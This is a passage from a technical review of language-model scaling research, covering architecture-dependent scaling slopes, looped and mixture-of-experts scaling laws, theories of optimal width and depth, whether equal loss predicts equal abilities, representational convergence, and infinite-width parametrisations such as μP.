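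The slopes differed greatly. The standard transformer had the steepest, at 0.54. The Performer, which saves compute by approximating attention (the operation that lets each token use information from the others), had a slope of 0.25. ALBERT, which uses the same parameters in every layer, had a slope of 0.08.

The ranking also changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, scored 66.2 on the SuperGLUE language tests at the small size, against 65.3 for the standard transformer. At the next size up it scored 70.5 against 74.0, and it stayed behind at every larger size. A researcher who compared the two only at the small size would have chosen the wrong one to scale up.

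Some of the architectures had no obvious larger version. Because ALBERT's layers share their parameters, adding layers makes the model slower without making it much bigger. The largest ALBERT needed nearly nine times as much computation as the smallest but had only 34 million parameters, up from 15 million, and it did worse on the tests. An ALBERT with as many parameters as Tay and colleagues' largest standard transformer would have needed an enormous amount of computation. With the Universal Transformer, which also repeats its layers, they first increased the number of repetitions. This used more FLOP but did not improve performance, so they made one component inside each layer about ten times wider instead. The "large Universal Transformer" in their results is therefore one of several models that could have had that name.

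Even the standard transformers in the study do not follow a single scaling rule. From the smallest size to the second largest, both the number of layers and their width increase. The largest has the same number of layers and width as the second largest, and is bigger only because the components inside each layer are bigger.

The slopes are rough estimates, because each comes from only a few model sizes and all the models were trained for the same number of steps regardless of size. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled up one of their largest models poorly. These problems make the exact ranking unreliable, but they do not account for the cases in which an architecture had no natural way to be scaled up.

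### Sparse and looped models

Later work has greatly improved our understanding of two of these unusual directions, mixture-of-experts models and looped models. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks (experts) in each layer, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. It therefore has two parameter counts, the total stored and the smaller number active on any token. A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding stored parameters. For these models, C ≈ 6ND holds only if N counts the parameters that each token passes through, with repeats included.

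For a given amount of training compute, a mixture-of-experts model generally performs better with more experts. According to McLeish and colleagues, Krajewski and colleagues (2024) found that a well-configured mixture-of-experts model beats an ordinary transformer at any compute budget. Adding experts takes more memory, because the computer has to store all of them.

Looping has a less clear-cut record. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models in which each token passed through 20 layers. In the ordinary models all 20 were different, while in the looped ones a shared block ran two, four or eight times. The team fitted Hoffmann's formula with the parameter count replaced by an effective count:

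N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec.

N_once is the number of parameters used once, N_rec the number in the shared block, and r the number of passes. φ measures how much repetition helps, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if repeating a block is as good as adding a new one. They measured φ = 0.46, so running a block four times is worth about 1.9 different blocks. In one of their examples, a model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

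On this evidence, looping is a poor use of compute. *Parcae* (2026), however, treats looping as a useful way to scale in its own right, and reports that the best number of passes and the best amount of data both grow with compute as power laws. *Parcae* fixed the number of stored parameters, so extra compute had to go into more passes or more text, whereas Schwethelm and colleagues fixed the computation per token, so each extra pass left their model with fewer distinct parameters. Whether looping is a good way to scale therefore depends on whether the developer can store a larger model.

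Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, combine both directions in one law. At Meta they varied the active parameters (300 million to 1 billion), the data, the number of experts and the number of passes. For models without experts, they write the effective parameter count after R passes as

N_eff = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂)),

where N_loop is the number of parameters in the shared block, κ₁ sets the most that looping can ever add, and κ₂ sets how quickly the gain runs out. They fitted this law to models with up to eight passes and used it to predict the loss at sixteen. The typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a power law like Schwethelm's and 0.257 for a law in which every pass counts fully. Schwethelm and colleagues had already described their power law as an approximation that holds only before the gain levels off.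 In mixture-of-experts models the limit is higher, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass.

The law gives different recommendations for the same training compute. At 5 × 10²¹ FLOP with 3 GB of memory for the parameters, the predicted best model has 1 billion active parameters, 8 times as many experts as it uses for each token, and two passes. With 10 GB, it has 1.6 billion active parameters, 16 times as many experts as it uses, and no looping. (These are predictions, and the second model is larger than any that Chen and colleagues used to fit the law.)

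Chen and colleagues also used about the same compute to train a looped model with 1.3 billion stored parameters and an unlooped model with 2.9 billion, then compared them on 14 tests. With four passes, the looped model roughly matched the unlooped one on two reasoning tests (31.5 against 29.8, and 41.5 against 42.9) but did much worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge (27.1 against 39.8). The looped model had trained on about half as much text, which may account for some of the difference in knowledge. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent effect of looping on reasoning in their much smaller models, so it is still uncertain whether looping especially helps reasoning.

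### The case for a constant shape

A defender of a natural scaling path can reply that all this variety affects the constants in scaling laws and leaves the exponents alone. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for this view. They write the loss of a transformer with width m and depth ℓ after training on D tokens as

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ,

where L₀ is the loss that no scaling removes, and the three coefficients depend on the data and the architecture.

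They derive each exponent from a general feature of language models. The training-time term comes from the softmax, the last step in a transformer, which turns scores into probabilities. When the correct next token is nearly certain, training adjustments shrink as the model approaches the right answer, so the loss falls as one over the cube root of training time. The width term arises because models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so the representations overlap, and the resulting interference falls in inverse proportion to width. The depth term arises because most layers make similar small corrections with partly independent errors, which average out as layers are added.

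The best shape follows from these terms. Adding 1% to the depth adds 1% to the parameter count, but adding 1% to the width adds 2%, because the count grows as depth × width². At the best shape, the width term must therefore be exactly twice the depth term, or the developer could lower the loss by exchanging one for the other. This gives

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ),

which does not depend on the size of the model. A model with ten times the parameters should be about 2.15 times as wide and 2.15 times as deep, like the 43-layer example at the start of this section. With width and depth in a fixed ratio, the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). This matches the exponent for data, so parameters and tokens should grow equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues found.

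Liu and Gore tested the formula on published models. They fitted it to 235 of Hoffmann's runs with the exponents free to vary, and obtained 0.87 for width, 0.97 for depth and 0.34 for data, compared with predictions of 1, 1 and 0.33. The depth exponent has an uncertainty of 0.20, so these runs don't determine it precisely. On Pythia, a public family of eight models, the cube-root law for training time held well, but the evidence for the width and depth terms comes from only six models. A third collection, Farseer, can't separate the effects of width and depth because all its models have the same ratio of width to depth. Kricheli and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in studies that used a single ratio of tokens to parameters.

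The fitted best ratio of width to depth is about 64 for Hoffmann's models and 37 for Pythia. Liu and Gore estimate from Hoffmann's data that any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the removable part of the loss by less than 5%. They attribute half of the removable loss on the compute-optimal frontier to limited training, a third to limited width, and a sixth to limited depth. If they are right, this would help explain why shape looked unimportant to researchers who compared models with fairly ordinary shapes.

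The formula fits Kaplan's extreme example less well. With the coefficients from Hoffmann's runs, it predicts a loss about 0.29 higher for the 6-layer model than for the 48-layer model, which is more than 10% of the total. Kaplan and colleagues saw a difference of less than 3%. Liu and Gore intend the formula for large models, and 6 layers may be too few for it to apply, but the mismatch suggests caution about using it for unusual shapes.

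Liu and Gore also note that Pythia, GPT-3 and Farseer all have ratios near the predicted optimum. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because developers may have copied shapes that had worked for others instead of finding the optimum by experiment, as Liu and Gore suppose they did. If the loss barely changes between ratios of 20 and 180, developers who copied a ratio in that range would have had little reason to change it.

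### Whether *Gemstones* contradicts it

Liu and Gore did not use the *Gemstones* models, which would make an unusually good test because their widths and depths vary separately. Coefficients from other models allow a rough comparison. For the three *Gemstones* models with about 1 billion parameters, the Pythia coefficients predict that the 36-layer model is best and the 8-layer model worst, which matches what McLeish and colleagues observed. Hoffmann's coefficients predict that the 36-layer and 18-layer models perform almost equally well and the 8-layer model much worse. The very narrow, very deep models that wasted compute also fit the theory, since their width-to-depth ratios are as low as 3.

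The predictions fit the half-billion-parameter group less well. Both sets of coefficients predict that a model with 28 layers will do better than one with 45, but McLeish and colleagues report that accuracy tended to rise with depth in this group too. The predicted difference is small, and the best ratio for their data and architecture may be lower than 37.

The two studies mostly answer different questions about how parameters should grow with compute. In the theory, the best path has an exponent of one half. The range from 0.46 to 0.80 shows how much estimates of that exponent vary with the method and the selection of runs, and it would be that wide even if the true value were exactly one half. The convex hull estimates are close to the theory, at 0.46 on the full data and 0.50 on the first 100 billion tokens. The formula fits are hard to reconcile with the theory, since they give exponents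 between 0.63 and 0.75 whichever runs are included. They may be this high because they describe each model by its parameter count alone, even though the models in the suite differ so much in shape. Fitting separate terms for width and depth to the same checkpoints would show whether this is the cause.

Other research raises doubts about a constant ratio of width to depth. McLeish and colleagues describe the literature on shape as extensive but somewhat inconclusive. They cite Levine and colleagues (2020), who found that in large models the best depth grows only as the logarithm of width, so very large models should be much wider relative to their depth than small ones. They also cite Henighan and colleagues (2020), who found that the best ratio varies with the type of data and is as low as 5 for mathematics. Henighan's result is compatible with Liu and Gore's account, since they expect the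 coefficients to depend on the data, but Levine's is not.

Their theory also predicts that, if the underlying mechanisms are unchanged, mixture-of-experts and looped models should have the same exponents as ordinary transformers and differ only in their coefficients. The limit that Chen and colleagues found on the benefit of looping is compatible with this prediction, because even unlimited depth would leave the width term in place. The very different slopes in Tay's study are also compatible with it, because they describe raw performance without subtracting the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and so can differ even between architectures with equal exponents. If the prediction is right, a better architecture lowers the compute needed for a given loss by a constant factor, and a forecaster could account for it by shifting the old curve sideways. Liu and Gore leave open the possibility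 of architectures with better exponents, for which such a shift would not be enough.

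## Experiments on whether different routes reach the same abilities

In the thousandfold example, a very large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a great deal of text had almost the same predicted loss. If abilities depend on loss alone, these two models can do the same things. But models with the same average loss can have very different abilities, as Wei's weighted sum of accuracies showed. Loss is also averaged over all tokens, while a test score depends only on the few that make up the answers.

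### Scores plotted against loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main ones had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team gave each model 12 tests, ranging from trivia to school mathematics, about every 43 billion tokens and plotted the scores against the model's loss at that point.

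The points from all three models fell on a single curve for each test, whereas each model would have had its own curve if size mattered beyond its effect on loss. By the end of training, the smallest model had been trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 80, so the models had reached similar losses with very different combinations of size and data. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, also largely followed common curves. Meta's LLaMA models did too, except that the 65-billion-parameter model did worse early in training than smaller ones with the same loss.

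The correlation between loss and score was very strong on some tests (−0.994 on TriviaQA), but this is weaker evidence for path independence than it looks, because loss and scores both improve over any training run and would be correlated even if every model had its own curve. The evidence for path independence is that the curves overlap, which the team judged largely by eye.

On the four hardest tests, including MMLU and the GSM8K math word problems, all three main models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on these tests. The evidence that size has no effect on the harder abilities beyond its effect on loss therefore comes mainly from three models.

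Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, asked whether loss could also predict the scores of models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They then related the average error rate on 17 tests to the loss L by the formula

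Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ determine how the error falls as the loss does. They fitted this formula to six models, five of which had 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 640 tokens per parameter, the predicted average error was within 3.6% of the true figure. Training at one ratio of data to parameters therefore told the team a good deal about a very different ratio, as path independence would imply.

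For a 6.9-billion-parameter model with 20 tokens per parameter, the prediction was within 0.05%. This precision was partly luck, because the prediction was off by 10.64% when the team left its largest model out of the fit. Predictions for single tests were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. Predictions of an average over many tests can be accurate because mistakes on individual tests cancel out.

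### Training data changes which abilities come with a given loss

Du's team kept the training text and architecture fixed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed them and watched what happened to loss-to-loss curves. Such a curve plots a model's loss on one body of text against its loss on another, or on the correct answers to a test. For losses Lₓ and L_y on two datasets, the team used the formula

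L_y ≈ K(Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y,

where Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given text can reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. The team trained a model from scratch with one feature changed and checked whether its checkpoints landed on the old curve. If they did, the change affected how quickly the model improved but not which test loss came with a given loss on ordinary text.

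Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing the training text moved the curve a long way. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it slightly, and changing the model size, context length (how much text the model can take in at once) or optimisation settings hardly moved it. The architectures included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The table gives the losses for six of the team's models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens.

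| Model | Training text | Average on five bodies of text | Average on five tests | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 3.23 | 4.51 |

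The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and C4 (general web pages) have the same architecture, size and amount of training, and the same average loss on ordinary text. But the FineWeb-Edu model is far better on MMLU, and the C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag. By contrast, Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text perform very similarly, though when both are trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba is slightly worse on ordinary text and somewhat better on the tests.

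These models are small, and a lower loss on the correct answers doesn't always mean that a model gets more questions right. One of the Mamba models never beat chance on a hard science test, although its loss on the answers followed the curve. The team also cites Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who changed the relation between loss and accuracy by adding layers gradually during training. So architecture and training method may make little difference only within the range of common practice.

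When models are trained on different texts, "the same loss" is ambiguous because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) illustrate this with Gadre's models in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. When they measured loss on C4, models trained on the RedPajama collection appeared better at a given loss than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared better.

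If Mayilvahanan and colleagues are right, a developer can enlarge a model or replace its architecture without much changing the abilities that come with each level of loss. The same is true of adding data only if the new text resembles the old. A developer who runs out of web pages and turns to code or textbooks changes the relation between loss and abilities. Even removing duplicates from The Pile changed it slightly. A forecaster could therefore apply that relation across model sizes more safely than across different companies' data.

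### Equal loss and further training

The results so far concern models tested right after pre-training. Developers usually then fine-tune these models, training them further on examples of particular tasks. Several experiments have found that models with the same loss respond differently to fine-tuning.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, pre-trained and fine-tuned over 200 transformers with 5 million to 30 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, loss depended strongly on size and only weakly on shape, as Kaplan and colleagues had found. After fine-tuning, performance depended much less on size, and deep, narrow models did unusually well. One deep model with 1.1 billion parameters had a worse pre-training loss than a standard model with 2.9 billion (1.564 against 1.487), but it scored higher on the SuperGLUE language tests (79.3 against 78.0) and on two other benchmarks.

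Differences of this size can be noise. For example, two of the models had exactly the same loss, but one was 1.2 points ahead on SuperGLUE and 0.7 behind on the related GLUE tests. More convincingly, at each of four standard sizes, Tay and colleagues found a deeper model that had a higher loss than the standard one but did at least as well on average after fine-tuning, with advantages ranging from 0.02 to 0.89 points. They accept that a tiny model will not beat a huge one, and claim only that loss is a poor guide when choosing between models of roughly similar size.

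A recent example suggests that depth also matters in newer designs. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a transformer with 64 layers of width 2,048 and one with 256 layers of width 1,024. By the 12 × depth × width² rule, both have about 3.2 billion parameters, and both were trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the tests. Mayilvahanan's team also varied depth and width and saw no effect, but in much smaller models.

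Training settings can matter in the same way. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step of training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning, the two models with the higher losses did noticeably better than the one with the lowest. Lower loss usually went with better results after fine-tuning, but three of the five groups of models included exceptions.

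Liu, Xie and colleagues offer an explanation in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly, then trained models until their loss was almost that low. The models learned to fill in a hidden word instead of predicting the next one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes from its input, to see what information was easy to extract from them.

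Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the dataset, and models kept improving when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. The team also trained one transformer with an extra objective designed to worsen its later performance. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for a normally trained transformer of the same size, but its accuracy on one task was 42.3%, against 49.2% for the normal one. A table of the exactly correct probabilities has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but using it as a representation gave an accuracy of only 39.7% on the same task.

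Liu's team attributes the differences to the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters move slightly. Text is never fully predictable, so each batch still shifts the parameters slightly even at the lowest loss. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, these shifts move the parameters towards flatter solutions with the same minimal loss. A larger network can compute the same function as a smaller one and also has other solutions, so its flattest solution is at least as flat. In the experiments, models with flatter solutions did better on later tasks.

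A simple artificial language shows why flatness might help. Each sentence has equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model has to guess one that is hidden. One network can do this perfectly by counting brackets, and another by combining many random features. If the next task is to count the mismatch between left and right brackets in any string, only the first network has already computed what it needs. The team proved that the flattest solution is the counting one, and that a classifier trained on top of it with n examples learns the new task perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

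Du and colleagues object that Liu's theory covers only models close to the lowest possible loss, and that today's large models are far from it. They also point out that earlier counterexamples, including Tay's, involved fine-tuning, whereas they tested models with prompts alone. This difference in testing largely reconciles the results. All models at the lowest possible loss give the same probabilities for ordinary text, so Liu's models can't differ much in how they complete it, but they do differ in how useful they are as a starting point for fine-tuning on something else.

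For models trained on the same data, equal loss therefore seems to be good evidence of similar abilities before further training, but weaker evidence afterwards. This matters because people mostly use models that have had further training. Gadre and colleagues also leave open how much heavy pre-training of a small model still helps after further training. *Nexus* (2026) describes a change to the training algorithm that gives better test results at nearly the same pre-training loss, in experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

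### Why single scores are hard to predict even along one path

Gadre's poor predictions for HellaSwag don't show that abilities depend on the route, because all routes could share one curve from loss to score that is too irregular to extrapolate. In the notation of the first section, f(x) = h(c(x)) can be true even when h is hard to predict.

The way multiple-choice tests are scored is one source of irregularity. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, one question at a time. They started with the log probability that a model gives to the correct answer among all possible continuations. Next, they kept only the listed choices and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. They then gave the model a point if the correct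 choice had the highest probability.

At each stage, they measured how closely each question's result correlated with training compute within a model family. On the ARC Challenge science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start, but only 40% did after the rescaling. The final step, converting the results to accuracy, reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

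Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives 2% probability to the correct answer and 1% to the most likely wrong one, with the rest going to continuations that are not among the choices. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, so the loss on that answer has fallen, but the model now gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and the average loss on ordinary text contains little information about them.

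Scoring does not fully explain the apparent threshold. Du and colleagues repeated their MMLU analysis using the probability of the correct choice, which can rise gradually, and still found no improvement over chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. If some abilities do have such thresholds, we can't tell when they will appear from the results of models whose loss is still above the threshold.

Lourie and colleagues reexamined all 46 tests for which Gadre's team had results to see how common irregular curves are. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Gadre's 17 tests had been selected because small models could already do them, so the success with the average partly reflects that choice. However, Gadre's models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so some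 flat curves may only mean that the test was too hard for them.

The details of a test can also change its curve. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean scaling law in those of Magnusson and colleagues (2025), who used a different architecture and a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's results, apparently because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

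The researchers who doubt that scores are predictable still accept a link between loss and ability. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues still report that carefully chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity, but their working assumption is Mayilvahanan's finding, which they call "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). This correspondence is enough for a researcher choosing between two training methods on the same data, because the method with the lower loss should also produce the better abilities. A forecaster predicting a future model's score also needs to know the shape of the curve.

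### Whether models come to represent the world alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. If so, models trained on images and models trained on text would come to represent the world in similar ways. So would models that reached the same loss by different routes, which would make path independence much less surprising.

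To test this, researchers must compare representations across models. The individual numbers in two models have no common meaning, so researchers compare relations between inputs instead. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the few inputs whose representations are closest to each input in each model, and counts how many of these neighbours the two models share. If "dog" has "wolf" and "cat" as its neighbours in one model, and "wolf" and "horse" in another, the models share one neighbour out of two. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities between all pairs of inputs, and is 1 when the patterns match exactly.

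According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), Huh's team found a strong correlation between how well models perform and how similar their representations are. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, Gröger and colleagues then showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that a similarity score can rise just because the models are larger, or because of how researchers combine comparisons between many layers. They corrected for this by shuffling the inputs, which destroys any real correspondence, to measure how much similarity chance alone would produce.

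After the correction, the upward trend in CKA largely disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours remained. Larger models increasingly agreed on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger's team therefore argues for a narrower hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA when researchers applied it to the highest score among many layers. It considers whether models also converge on the larger pattern an open question.

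High similarity can also come from a shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studies language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random parameters. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same things. The result does not refute Huh's hypothesis, which concerns how similarity changes as trained models improve, and it relies on raw CKA scores, which Gröger's team distrusts.

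The same study found that models agreed most in the layers that process the input, and most strongly on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Two models can therefore represent a question similarly and still answer it differently. Conversely, Liu's table of correct probabilities and his trained transformers gave nearly the same predictions from very different representations. If the similarity measure picks up the information a task needs, similar representations would be good evidence that two models make similar information available for later training, but they would not show that the models use it equally well.

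*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues for this reason that the hypothesis needs a test based on what representations do in a task. Model stitching comes closer to such a test. Researchers connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and check whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls this a rigorous test of whether the two are interchangeable. For path independence, the most useful models to compare, on individual questions as well as average scores, would be those that reached the same loss on the same data by different routes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that such models may have learned very similar representations, but leave open whether they also behave alike.

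## Mathematical theory of very large networks

Theorists study what happens to a network as its width grows without limit, whereas experiments can only compare models that someone has trained. If a network always approached the same infinitely wide version, enlarging it would have a natural meaning, because each wider network would approximate that version more closely. Whether it does depends on how the developer changes the initial weights and learning rates as the network widens.

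### Why widening a network requires a rule

Suppose a unit in one layer receives signals from n units in the layer below. It multiplies each signal by a weight (an adjustable parameter) and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random numbers that average zero, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as √n. To keep signals the same size in a wider network, the developer has to start with weights of typical size 1/√n.

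Training removes much of this cancellation. Each adjustment to the weights depends on the signals that passed through them, so the adjustments line up with similar later signals, and a sum of n aligned terms grows as n. The adjustments therefore have to shrink as 1/n, faster than the initial weights do. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can ruin a wide one, as Metz found with his image classifiers. When Yang, Hu and colleagues widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten.

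A parametrisation is a rule for how each layer's initial weights and learning rate change with width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) studies a large family of such rules. In a network of width n, each layer's weights are n^(−a) times a set of trainable numbers whose initial typical size is n^(−b), and the learning rate is proportional to n^(−c). The exponents a and b can differ between layers. Different exponents can describe the same rule. For example, adding ½ to every a, subtracting ½ from every b and subtracting 1 from c leaves the network's output unchanged at every step of training.

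### One finite network with two infinite versions

A very small network is enough to show that the rule matters. It takes one number x as input, passes it to n hidden units and produces one number as output:

f(x) = s × Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx).

The weights uᵢ and vᵢ start as random numbers of typical size 1, φ is a fixed curve such as tanh, and s is a fixed multiplier. Training on an example x₀ changes each uᵢ by

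−(learning rate) × χ × s × vᵢ φ′(uᵢx₀) x₀,

where χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output.

The neural tangent rule and the mean-field rule are two established ways to widen this network. The table uses constants chosen so that the rules agree exactly at a width of 100.

| | Neural tangent rule | Mean-field rule |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier s | 1/√n | 10/n |
| Learning rate | η | ηn/100 |
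| Typical output before training | same at every width | falls as 1/√n |
| Change in one hidden weight per step | falls as 1/√n | same at every width |
| Change in the output per step | same at every width | same at every width |

At width 100, both rules give s = 0.1 and a learning rate of η, so they describe the same network trained in the same way. At a width of one million, each hidden weight moves as far per step under the mean-field rule as it did at width 100, but only a hundredth as far under the neural tangent rule. The output still changes under the neural tangent rule because a million tiny movements all push it in the same direction.

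In the infinite limit of the neural tangent rule, the hidden weights stay practically at their random starting values. Training on x₀ then changes the output for any other input x by −η × K(x, x₀) × χ, where

K(x, x₀) = average of [φ(ux)φ(ux₀) + v²φ′(ux)φ′(ux₀) x x₀]

over the random starting values of u and v. K is called a kernel, and it measures how similar the network takes two inputs to be. Because u and v hardly move, K stays fixed throughout training. The network can learn which outputs go with which inputs, but its idea of which inputs are alike is the one it started with.

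Under the mean-field rule, u and v change appreciably at any width, so the network's measure of similarity adapts to the task. This is called feature learning, where the features are the numbers that the hidden units compute. The 100-unit network therefore has two infinitely wide versions that behave differently, and nothing about the network itself is a reason to prefer either. *Tensor Programs V* makes the same point about practical rules, which a developer can make agree at any chosen width but which diverge at other widths.

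The difference is especially important for models that developers pre-train and then adapt. Yang and Hu prove that in the kernel limit, pre-training is no better than a random start for learning a later task, even if the developer fine-tunes the whole network. Their example is Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers. The representations of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but in networks that learn features, the cities separated from the states as width increased.

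### Every stable rule gives one of two kinds of limit

Yang and Hu's main theorem extends this contrast to their whole family of rules. They call a rule stable if the signals and outputs do not grow with width during training, and nontrivial if training changes the output at all. They prove that every stable, nontrivial rule has an infinite-width limit, which either learns features or behaves as a fixed kernel method, but not both.

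The type of limit depends on an exponent r, which Yang and Hu calculate from a, b and c. During training, the features in the last hidden layer change by an amount proportional to n^(−r). Stability requires r to be at least zero. If r = 0, the features still change in the limit. If r is even slightly above zero, they do not, and all of training reduces to the kernel formula above. The neural tangent rule has r = ½. Yang and Hu had to prove that training follows the kernel formula whenever the features stop changing, because they define a kernel limit by that formula, not by the absence of feature learning.

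The standard parametrisation, the default in common software, has a kernel limit. With plain gradient descent, its learning rate has to fall as 1/n to keep the outputs from blowing up, and in the limit the features then do not change during training. Ordinary finite networks trained this way clearly do learn features. Yang and Hu point out that this does not contradict their theorem, which concerns only the limit. An infinite version can therefore lack an ability that real networks have.

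The theorem covers fully connected networks (simpler than transformers) trained by plain gradient descent, where the curve φ is tanh or a smooth version of another common curve. Depth and the number of training steps stay fixed while width grows. The dichotomy can fail outside these conditions. For example, a network with no φ, in which only the first layer is trained, both learns features and follows a fixed kernel.

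### The case for one canonical rule

Many rules in the family let the network learn features, so choosing between them requires a further criterion. Yang and Hu require every layer to change as much as it can without making the network unstable. They prove that only one rule does this, apart from equivalent ways of writing it, and call it the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. In the two-layer example, μP is the mean-field rule.

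Adam is the most common kind of training algorithm for large models. Under μP, a developer who doubles the width of a network trained with Adam halves the learning rate of the hidden and output layers and leaves that of the input layer unchanged. The developer also halves the variance of the initial weights in the hidden layers, divides it by four in the output layer and leaves it unchanged in the input layer.

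*Tensor Programs V* argues that μP is also the only rule under which the best settings for a small network stay the best for a large one. Under any other feature-learning rule in the family, some layer stays at its starting values in the infinite limit, so that layer's learning rate has no effect there. It does have an effect in a finite network, so its best value can't be found from the limit. Under μP, each layer's learning rate has about the same effect at every large width.

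This makes μP the strongest candidate for a natural way to widen a network. It follows from a principle that doesn't depend on any particular task or dataset, and it gives a practical prediction that researchers can test.

### Settings copied from a small model to a large one

Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the prediction by tuning small models and copying the settings to large ones. Their cleanest experiment used a translation model with 40 million parameters. With the same total compute for tuning, they could try either 5 combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated the search 25 times. Under μP, settings copied from the narrow model gave the full model a median score of 35.33 on a standard measure of translation quality, against 35.00 for settings tuned on the full model itself. The gap was larger at the 25th percentile, with 35.27 against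 33.62. When they copied settings under the standard parametrisation, training failed.

Their largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model, with layers of width 256 instead of 4,096, using only 7% as much compute as the large model's pre-training. With the resulting settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98 and was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the whole set of tests. A new run with OpenAI's original settings reached a loss of 2.03.

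Some of the improvement may come from differences other than μP. The new run mistakenly used a different form of attention from the μP model. The μP model also used higher-precision arithmetic, because it had kept breaking down at the lower precision that the original used. The test shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work well in a large one, but not how much of the gain was due to μP.

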